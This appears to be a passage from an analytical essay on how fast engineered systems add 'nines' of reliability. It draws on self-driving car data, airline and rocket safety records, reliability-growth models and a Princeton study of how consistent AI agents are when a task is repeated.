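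Companies that test self-driving cars in California report each year how often a human took over from the software, an event the state calls a disengagement. Each mile in the table counts as one attempt, so 1,000 miles per disengagement is three nines.

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Nines per mile | Months per nine since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | 3.10 | |
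| 2016 | 5,000 | 3.70 | 20 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 3.75 | Almost no change |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 4.04 | 41 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 4.48 | 55 |

The first two rows are approximate because they were converted from Consumer Watchdog's rounded rates. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Waymo (2019), and the last comes from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

Waymo gained about 1.4 nines in five years, or one every 44 months. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies a faster pace of one nine every 20 to 30 months. At Waymo's pace, adding the four nines that a demo lacks would take more than 14 years.

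Waymo's progress also slowed, from 0.6 nines in the first year to less than 0.8 in the next four years combined. Unless Waymo reduced its effort, it needed more work per nine in the later years, which counts against the premise that every nine takes the same amount of work.

But the data are too poor to settle the matter. A rate can get worse because the testing got harder, and it doesn't measure how difficult the miles were. Waymo drove 635,860 miles in California in 2016, most of them on surface streets in and around Mountain View, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017). It drove only 352,000 miles in the state in 2017 and 1.2 million in 2018.

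Companies also report different things as disengagements, and some takeovers matter much more than others, which is why 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* calls disengagements a "messy statistic." In its 2019 post, Waymo presented the halving of its disengagement rate as progress, but a year later it said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt, the chief technology officer of its rival Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use. He had no obvious motive to criticize the metric, since Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen 134% in a year.

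### Crashes without a driver

Without a human driver, nobody in the car can take over, so crashes become the natural measure. Waymo publishes data comparing its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, nines per mile | Human drivers, nines per mile |
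|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Waymo is therefore about 0.7 nines ahead of human drivers on injuries of any kind and 1.3 nines ahead on serious ones. The company produces these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

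Waymo's lead over human drivers is probably too large to be explained by differences in how the two are measured, but its exact size may be off. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, its injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the cities in the data gets much snow.

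The trend in reliability is harder to judge than the level because each row below covers all driverless miles up to that point, and the first row includes only those in Phoenix and San Francisco.

| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes than humans | Nines ahead | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Nines ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 22 million (2024) | 73% | 0.6 | | |
| 56.7 million | | | 85% | 0.8 |
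| 170 million | 82% | 0.7 | 92% | 1.1 |
| 220 million (March 2026) | 82% | 0.7 | 94% | 1.2 |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | 82% | 0.7 | 95% | 1.3 |

The earlier rows come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, a peer-reviewed study, and two Waymo updates, one at 170 million miles and one at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes the peer-reviewed study.

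Reliability on injury crashes has improved by less than 0.2 nines in the roughly two years since 2024, a pace of more than a decade per nine. The injury crash rate relative to humans has not changed over the last 100 million miles, and the absolute rate seems to have risen. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023. The rate is now 0.67. But the earlier figure is based on only about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, too few to show whether the cars got worse.

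One reason for the plateau is that Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Its injury crashes are 96% below the human level at intersections, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below and make up nearly half of those that remain. A car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, so better software may not prevent many of these crashes. Expansion may be another reason, because a company whose cars are more reliable than they need to be can accept some loss of reliability to enter places where driving is harder.

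Serious-injury crashes seem to be falling faster. Adding a nine has taken roughly three years, measured from the study covering 56.7 million miles. But the latest figure corresponds to only about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If the human rate was similar in the earlier updates, Waymo had already had about three by 170 million miles, and the percentage would have improved since then because the cars kept driving without another. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times as high.

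Waymo's disengagement and injury-crash records measure different events, so they can't be read as one curve. A test driver takes over when something might go wrong, and most takeovers would not have ended in an injury. Waymo had a disengagement every 30,000 miles in 2020 and an injury crash every 1.5 million miles by mid-2026. Treated as a single series, these figures give a gain of 1.7 nines in five and a half years, or one every 39 months, which matches the earlier pace only by coincidence. The change of measure alone would have produced most or all of that apparent gain, even if the cars had stayed the same.

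### The services in late 2026

Waymo took years to make its cars good enough to run without drivers, but after that, their use grew much faster than their reliability. Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year for the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Its paid rides grew 25-fold in two years, from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 a week in April 2025, while the injury-crash rate barely changed.

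Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls that each cover 4,488 vehicles, which is apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerns cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing, and paused them in May 2026 because cars were entering construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It resumed freeway rides later that year. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California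 restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the company then took its cars off freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo's recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in the crash figures. At about 4 million miles a week on all roads, that is roughly one incident per 2 million miles, which is about as rare as injury crashes, though the rate per freeway mile must be higher. A service can therefore have more than six nines per mile on the published measure and still lose permission to use a whole class of road because of another kind of failure.

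Tesla is well behind in driverless miles, but its total is growing quickly. It started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human monitors. By August 2026, four years after Karpathy left the company, its Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but didn't say how many of them were driven with a monitor.

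Even the size of Tesla's fleet is unclear. A crowd-sourced tracker counts more than 1,300 vehicles. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) finds that riders had logged fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. In one week of September, only eight Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin, according to *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026).

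NHTSA has two open inquiries into Tesla, neither of which is a finding of fault. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) begins an audit of how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) opens a review of a petition that alleges speeding by Tesla robotaxis, and lists no crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), written by a critic of Tesla, argues from federal crash reports that the company's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than its miles. Tesla has too few unsupervised miles to compare with Waymo on serious injuries, which human drivers cause or suffer only about once in 5 million miles.

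Karpathy told Patel that he expected Tesla's approach to scale better than Waymo's, which relies on more sensors. So far Waymo has kept its lead, but Tesla's first full year without monitors isn't over.

### Are the people really gone?

Karpathy warned Patel that an empty driver's seat can be misleading. He said companies run elaborate centers from which people help the cars, so "we haven't actually removed the person" but have moved them out of sight. He admitted that he didn't know how Waymo's system worked and that he was "just making stuff up" in one of his guesses about it.

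A remote driver steers the car from a distance, while a remote assistant answers a question when the car is stuck but leaves the driving to the software. Kusano and colleagues state that Waymo's cars had no human driver, in the vehicle or remotely, which rules out remote driving but not remote assistance. At Tesla, people sometimes drive the cars remotely. The company reported a crash that it classed as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, and Motorhead counts five cases in the latest crash reports in which remote operators intervened.

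A self-driving car that stops and asks a remote helper for advice may avoid a crash it would have had on its own, so nines calculated from crash rates describe the reliability of the car and its helpers together. The car's own failure rate would have to include its requests for help, which crash statistics omit. Similarly, an AI agent can hand its hard cases to a person. This can be safe and cheap long before the model could do the whole job alone, but it still requires staff who can answer in time.

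### Objections to the comparison

Patel put several objections to Karpathy, each of which would make agents faster to mature than cars. One is that driving errors cost more. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to deploy if it had to meet that standard. (His two figures don't fit together, since 400,000 miles in seven years is 57,000 miles a year. The mileage is closer to the human rate in Waymo's data, which is one injury crash per 265,000 miles.)

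Karpathy replied that production software does have to meet such a standard, because it would be "very easy" for an agent to break an important system once in seven years. Patel added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would finish seven years of human work much sooner. Similarly, Waymo's fleet covers 400,000 miles about every 17 hours.

The record since then supports Patel's objection in one respect. California closed its freeways to Waymo over incidents that injured nobody, but a company needs no state permit to let an agent edit its code. Agents can therefore start work with fewer nines than cars could, in any job where the employer will accept the losses. Karpathy had already conceded this for work in which failures do little harm. His claim about production code is about the harm software can do, and the history of self-driving cars isn't evidence for or against it.

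Patel then objected that much of the time went into basic perception and common sense, which language models, including those that read images, now already have. If someone is waving traffic down the road, he said, such a model will have some idea of how to respond without special training. Putting agents to work in a new field would then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability the models already have. He granted that they are more general than driving software, but said they still make mistakes and have many gaps.

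Waymo's expansion to 15 metropolitan areas supports the claim about new cities, but its November recalls support Karpathy's view. After more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars still mishandled police hand signals, a failure very close to Patel's example. They had also learned to drive on freeways but not to stay out of closed lanes. These failures of driving software don't prove that a general model would make the same mistakes. But they show that a system can perform well across a field and still lack a skill that a human beginner would have, and that the gap may become apparent only after years of use.

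Patel also argued that another copy of an agent costs far less than another car, and that agents are less bound by response time. A driving model has to react immediately on a computer inside the car, which limits its size, while an agent doing office work can take longer and use a much larger model. Karpathy mostly agreed, but said that having to build the computers to run agents would somewhat limit how fast they could be deployed at a large scale.

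Of Patel's objections, this one has the most support. Seventeen years after Google started, Waymo has fewer than 5,000 cars, and each new one requires a vehicle, sensors and upkeep. Software has no such limit, but cheap copying mainly shortens the time between having a reliable agent and using it everywhere. It improves reliability only indirectly, because more copies in use run into rare failures sooner, and developers can then fix them. Copying also spreads flaws, as in Waymo's recalls, each of which apparently covered the entire fleet.

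Karpathy finally noted that law, insurance and public attitudes also take time. People had learned to disable a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it, and he asked what the equivalent would be for agents. Waymo's progress on freeways now depends on state regulators. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can drive on freeways, and that the state has not said how long its review will take.

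## How fast did other engineered systems add nines?

Karpathy drew his rule about nines from self-driving cars. If it holds for engineering in general, other systems with long safety records should have taken the same time to add each nine, or at least the same amount of work. Few industries record the amount of work, so most of the comparison has to use years instead.

### Airliners

Commercial aviation has one of the longest records. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor of management science, tracks the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding, counting both accidents and deliberate attacks. The risks below come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

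| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Nines per boarding | Years per nine since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 5.5 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 6.4 | 32 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 6.9 | 21 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7.1 | 31 |

Flying became 39 times safer, a gain of 1.6 nines. That is one nine every 30 years, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The pace has held up well, and Barnett sees no sign of a lower limit on the risk.

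Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts 8.3 million jet flights in 1975 and 35.2 million in 2025, so the later gains took many more flights than earlier ones that took the same number of years.

Much of the improvement came from new designs. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, which entered service in 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988. Their latest ten-year averages are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, an improvement of 1.8 nines from the first to the fourth. The third generation brought navigation displays and terrain warnings, and its rate of crashes into terrain was 87% below the second's. The fourth brought fly-by-wire controls, which use a computer to keep the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and its rate of loss-of-control accidents was 91% below the third's.

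Airbus has an interest in this explanation, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. The averages for the two oldest generations also date from decades ago, when training and air traffic control were worse. Only the two newest generations can be compared in the same year, and they differ by about half a nine. That gap may partly reflect which airlines fly the older jets.

Barnett's figures also show that safety depends heavily on the operator. In 2018–22, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. That gap is almost 1.6 nines, as much as the whole world gained in half a century, so operators can evidently add some nines by adopting what others already know.

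### Rockets

Rockets improved far more slowly for most of their history. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) counted 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999, or 1 in 11. *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989* (Dinkel and Hark, 2017) counted 142 in 2,309 between 1989 and October 2017, or 1 in 16. Both counts include launches that left a satellite in the wrong orbit. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap, but it implies a gain of 0.16 nines in about 25 years. At that pace, a full nine would take about 150 years. Dinkel and Hark expected the failure rate to be no better than 1 in 25 by 2030.

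Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* lists 330 launches in 2025, of which 9, or 1 in 37, failed to reach orbit. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because the site defines failure more narrowly than Chang did. It lists 398 failures through 2025, barely more than Chang found through 1999. The improvement was also concentrated in the US, whose rockets failed to reach orbit in 2 of 181 attempts. Rockets from all other countries failed in 7 of 149, or 1 in 21.

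Most of the US launches used SpaceX's Falcon 9. doc.surf's *List of Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy launches*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, lists 631 launches of the Falcon family in 16 years, with two failures in flight and one partial failure. The current version, Block 5, first flew in 2018 and has failed once in 564 launches. The other two failures were among the family's other 67 launches, most of them earlier. The failure rate fell from 1 in 34 to 1 in 564, a gain of 1.2 nines in about eight years, or one nine every six and a half years.

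That estimate rests on three failures, so it could be badly off. One failure in 564 launches is compatible with a true rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22,000. The early record also leaves out a rocket that exploded on the pad before a test, and including it would make the estimated improvement faster.

SpaceX could practise landings at little cost because it used boosters that other companies would have thrown away after launch. The first successful landing came in December 2015, after several failed attempts. Boosters have since landed in 586 of 599 attempts, according to *List of Falcon 9 first-stage boosters*. That is 1.7 nines, one fewer than Block 5 has for launches. Customers can accept the lower reliability because their satellites are already on the way to orbit when the booster tries to land.

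The Space Shuttle could not be tested as cheaply. A NASA safety study described by collectSPACE put the risk of losing the shuttle and its crew at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, up to and including the Challenger disaster in 1986. Managers at the time believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, which overstated the shuttle's reliability by four nines.

### Telephone exchanges and cloud services

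Telephone engineers aimed for many nines from the start. The Bell System designed its first large electronic exchange, which entered service in 1965, to be down for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year. That is slightly more than five nines of uptime. The exchange had duplicate processors, so that one could take over if the other failed. Two hours in 40 years was a design target, so it can't be used to measure how fast reliability improved, but the design does show that engineers can add nines by adding backup parts instead of perfecting each part.

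When engineers add nines by duplicating parts, each nine should take the same amount of work as long as the parts fail independently. If a server is down 1% of the time, two such servers are both down 0.01% of the time, and three are all down 0.0001% of the time. Each extra server adds two nines for the same price. But if a fault in their shared software brings down all the servers 0.1% of the time, the service can't exceed three nines, however many servers the company buys.

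Google's experience with its own services is closer to the second case. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, says that an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". The costs are spare machines and the time of engineers who could have been building new features. The factor of 100 is at best a rough guide, because the chapter presents it as a lesson from experience and doesn't say that an increment is always one nine. The book edition, O'Reilly's *Embracing Risk*, adds that users rarely notice extreme reliability because their phones and mobile networks fail more often than the service does.

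### Years per nine

In the annual ImageNet contest, machine learning programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, mostly after researchers switched to deep neural networks in 2012.

| System | Measure of failure | Period | Change | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines worldwide | Death, per boarding | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 13.7 million | 1.6 | 30 |
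| Rockets worldwide | Failed launch | 1957–99 to 1989–2017 | 1 in 11 to 1 in 16 | 0.16 | About 150 |
| Falcon family | Failed launch | Earlier versions to Block 5 | 1 in 34 to 1 in 564 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet winners | Object not among five guesses | 2010 to 2017 | 28.2% to 2.25% | 1.1 | 6.4 |

The failure rates have different units, but as with an agent's steps and tasks, the unit mainly affects the starting level, not the pace.

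The table shows no standard time per nine, since the slowest case took more than 20 times as long as the fastest. Karpathy's "march of nines" looks quick by comparison. His recollection of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months per nine, and even Waymo's slower takeover record implies 44 months. Four nines would take about 26 years at the pace of Falcon or ImageNet and 120 years at the airlines' pace. Judged by this history, a decade looks optimistic for agents, unless they have advantages that these systems lacked.

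### How much testing does the next nine take?

Reliability engineers do have a formula that relates improvement to work, and it is harsher than Karpathy's. In 1964 J. T. Duane studied equipment that failed during tests and that engineers then improved. It included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to SARS, the British Safety and Reliability Society. Duane found that the cumulative failure rate fell as a power of the test time:

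C(t) = λ·t^(−α)

Here *t* is the total test time, *C(t)* is the number of failures so far divided by *t*, λ sets the scale, and α is the growth rate. Because *C(t)* includes failures that engineers have since fixed, the current failure rate is lower, at (1 − α)·C(t). The formula is the same power law used in the earlier comparison of effort, with effort measured as test time.

In the 1970s Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model, known as Crow-AMSAA after the US Army's analysis centre. It treats failures as random events whose expected number by time *t* is λ·t^(1−α). This lets engineers calculate how uncertain their estimates are, which they couldn't do by drawing a line through the points as Duane did.

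Under both models, adding a nine multiplies the total test time by 10^(1/α). Later data showed that α varies, although Duane thought it was always about 0.5. NIST's *Duane plots* gives a usual range from 0.3, for minimally effective testing, to 0.6, for testing close to the best anyone achieves. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) reports medians for two types of military system.

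| Growth rate α | Where it applies | Total test time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Minimally effective testing | 2,150 |
| 0.32 | Military systems measured by time or distance, median | 1,330 |
| 0.47 | Missiles, median | 130 |
| 0.5 | Duane's general value | 100 |
| 0.6 | Close to the best achieved | 46 |

In NIST's example, a 1,500-hour test produced eight failures, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The gaps between failures grew as engineers made improvements. The estimated growth rate is 0.437, and by the end of the test the system could run an average of 333 hours between failures.

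Adding one more nine requires 3,330 hours between failures. To reach that, total test time must grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.437), or 194, to about 291,000 hours. A single machine running day and night would need 33 years, and engineers would have to deal with about 147 more failures. The next nine would take one machine more than 6,000 years.

Such projections are sensitive to their inputs. Another NIST example, in *Power law (Duane) model*, describes a test that also lasted 1,500 hours and ended at a similar 310 hours between failures, but its growth rate was 0.517, so its next nine would take about 15 years instead of 33. The 310-hour figure is itself uncertain, with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549 hours.

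A more basic problem is that improvement may stop. Jones points out in *The abcd Reliability Growth Model* that Duane's formula lets the failure rate fall toward zero forever, but in real tests it often levels off. In 14 sets of test data, the final failure rate averaged 14.4% of the initial one, and only four sets gained a full nine. The individual percentages are rough because Jones took each initial rate from the start of the test, when there were very few failures.

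The Department of Defense calculates a similar ceiling. If engineers address a share *m* of a system's initial failure rate, and each fix removes a fraction *d* of the failures it targets, the time between failures can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − m·d). Fixes in past programs removed about 70% of the failures they targeted, on average. At that rate, engineers who address 95% of the initial failure rate can at most triple the time between failures, a gain of about half a nine.

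So testing and repairing one design may never produce the next nine. A new design can raise the limit on reliability, as each generation of airliner seems to have done, but it also brings new faults. In The Space Review's tally of first orbital attempts by 48 rocket families, 21 failed and two more succeeded only partly.

### What made some systems faster

The clearest advantage of the systems that improved quickly was frequent, inexpensive trials. Falcon 9 flew 25 times in 2020 and 165 times in 2025, according to Newser's *SpaceX Continues Its Record-Setting Streak* (2026). The space shuttle flew only 25 times in its first five years. An ImageNet team could test a new program on thousands of photographs without damaging anything.

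Trials help only if engineers find out what went wrong. Of the 114 launch failures between 1980 and 1999 that Chang sorted by cause, 20 remained unexplained, nearly all of them Soviet or Russian. SpaceX can inspect most of its boosters after they fly, unlike companies that drop theirs in the ocean. In AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the airlines' trade association warns that late accident investigations hinder further improvement.

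Duplicate parts can add nines quickly, but only against failures that don't affect every copy. On its first flight in 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried a main and a backup guidance processor. Both ran software written for the slower Ariane 4, and the new rocket's higher speed caused an error that halted the two processors. The rocket exploded about 40 seconds after liftoff. Chang notes that nobody had tested the software under Ariane 5's flight conditions.

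These explanations come from looking back at a few cases, which isn't enough to establish how much each factor contributed. The cases are also biased toward successes. Airliners have a 50-year record because they were safe enough for people to keep flying, and Falcon 9 is included because it improved fast. Europe gave up on its early Europa rocket after repeated failures, so nobody knows how long its next nine would have taken. The Department of Defense complains that an "unacceptably high percentage" of its new systems miss their reliability targets in operational tests. A typical technology that starts out unreliable probably gains nines more slowly than the successful ones did, if it gains them at all.

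### Which advantages do agents have?

Agents can get through trials faster because many copies can run at once. In NIST's example, a thousand copies could complete the 33 years of testing in 12 days. Someone would still have to fix the roughly 147 failures they produced, so the bottleneck would move from running tests to correcting faults.

Software can record every command an agent issues, which makes a failed run much easier to reconstruct than a plane crash. But an engineer who finds the bad decision may not find a faulty part to replace. The cause lies in a model with billions of adjustable numbers, and retraining it to prevent one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere. The Department of Defense notes that software fixes may be more effective than its 70% average for past systems. If software fixes removed 95% of the failures they targeted, and engineers addressed 95% of the failure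 rate, the ceiling would rise to a full nine. Those figures are plausible for the ordinary code around a model, but less so for the model itself.

Agents also get new designs far more often than airliners, whose generations arrived 8 to 16 years apart. Developers replace models within months, so an agent need not stay at the reliability limit of one design for long. But users keep encountering new faults, which experience with the old model only partly helps them anticipate. Duplicate agents also cost little, though copies of one model may repeat the same mistake, as Ariane 5's processors did.

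A plane crash is public, and investigators look for its cause, but a wrong figure in an agent's report may go unnoticed and so uncorrected. Developers can catch such errors in tests where they know the right answer. But the Department of Defense advises that growth testing reflect how people will use a system, and people will use a general-purpose agent in far more situations than any developer can prepare tests for.

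## How consistent are agents when a task is repeated?

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose each succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Researchers average each measure over all the tasks in a test.

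| Measure | Same 80% of tasks every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@10 | 80% | 99.99999% |
| pass^10 | 80% | 11% |

The first agent is easier to manage because its failures are predictable. The second is more useful if an automatic test can recognize a correct result, because the agent can retry until its result passes. Without such a test, users can't tell which fifth of its work is wrong.

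Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test that introduced pass^k. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been just 2%, which means that many of its failures must have been on the same tasks.

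### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues built their reliability study around repeated runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline customer's request and passes if the bookings database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

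Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero. Some variation still remains, partly because servers group requests differently when busy, which changes the rounding errors. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, the injected tool faults described earlier, and altered date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

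They calculate outcome consistency as:

C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *pₜ* is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*. A task scores 1 if all five runs fail, the same as if all five succeed. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

An earlier preprint got this calculation wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so it effectively measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula slightly overestimates consistency when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

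The score C is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that two runs of the same task end differently, which is 0.625·(1 − C) when each task is run five times. Subtracting half of that chance from the average success rate gives the chance that both runs succeed, or pass^2. The table applies these conversions to the tracker's corrected scores, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Average success | Outcome consistency | Two runs end differently | Two runs both succeed |
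|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.69 | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 17% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.81 | 12% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 18% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 9% | 75% |

Across all 15 agents, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, so two runs of the same task ended differently 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest model, looks more consistent than GPT-5.5 because it failed steadily. On the τ-bench tasks alone, it succeeded 20.5% of the time but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

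Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. Another part of the explanation is probably that smaller models fail some tasks on every run, which counts as consistency.

### What improved in two years

The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (whether success survives faults and rewording) and predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results). It rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers call the gains over 24 months small compared with those in accuracy, but that depends on how the gains are measured, since the shortfall from a perfect score halved.

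Most of the increase came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.81 between those two models. Overall consistency, which also covers the agent's actions and resource use, rose only from 0.72 to 0.77. Newer models also broke fewer rules, but the overall score excludes safety because an average could hide rare, severe harm.

The gain in predictability comes partly from higher accuracy. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, which here is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure scores exactly its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.81, barely above the 0.80 it would have scored by claiming certainty every time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.82 despite a success rate of 71%.

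Users also need to know which tasks an agent is likely to have failed. To measure how well an agent's confidence indicates this, the researchers took pairs of one success and one failure and counted how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average success rate but the lowest score on this measure, so its confidence would be of little use for deciding which work to review.

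Progress also depended on the kind of task. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, GAIA accuracy rises from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while overall consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.76. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. One possible reason is that τ-bench permits only a short list of actions, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

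Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their costs and running times also varied, typically by 20% to 40% around the average. Someone who watches an agent do a job correctly once can't assume it will follow the same steps in the same order next time.

All 15 agents lost a larger share of their successes to reworded requests than to faults injected into their tools. With reworded instructions, they kept between 76% and 96% of their original success rate. GPT-4o wrote the new versions to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but a model can change a request by accident. In one published sample, from a stronger setting than the main results use, "3 checked bags" became a few bags, "three total".

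Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the success rate) and safety improved because developers trained for them. The researchers can't confirm this because developers keep their training methods private. If the researchers are right, training for consistency might improve it too.

### Errors in the tests

The faulty τ-bench tasks had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 52.8% of the original airline tasks and 71.8% of the cleaned set. Its predictability score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, as one would expect when a grader stops marking confident, correct work as wrong. Consistency did not improve reliably across agents, because a wrong answer key can make an agent fail the same task every time.

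Errors in the answer key also limit how many nines a test can measure. If 1% of the answers are wrong, an agent that does every task correctly will seem to have only two nines. The original τ-bench airline set had errors in nearly half its tasks, so it could not reliably identify an agent with even one nine.

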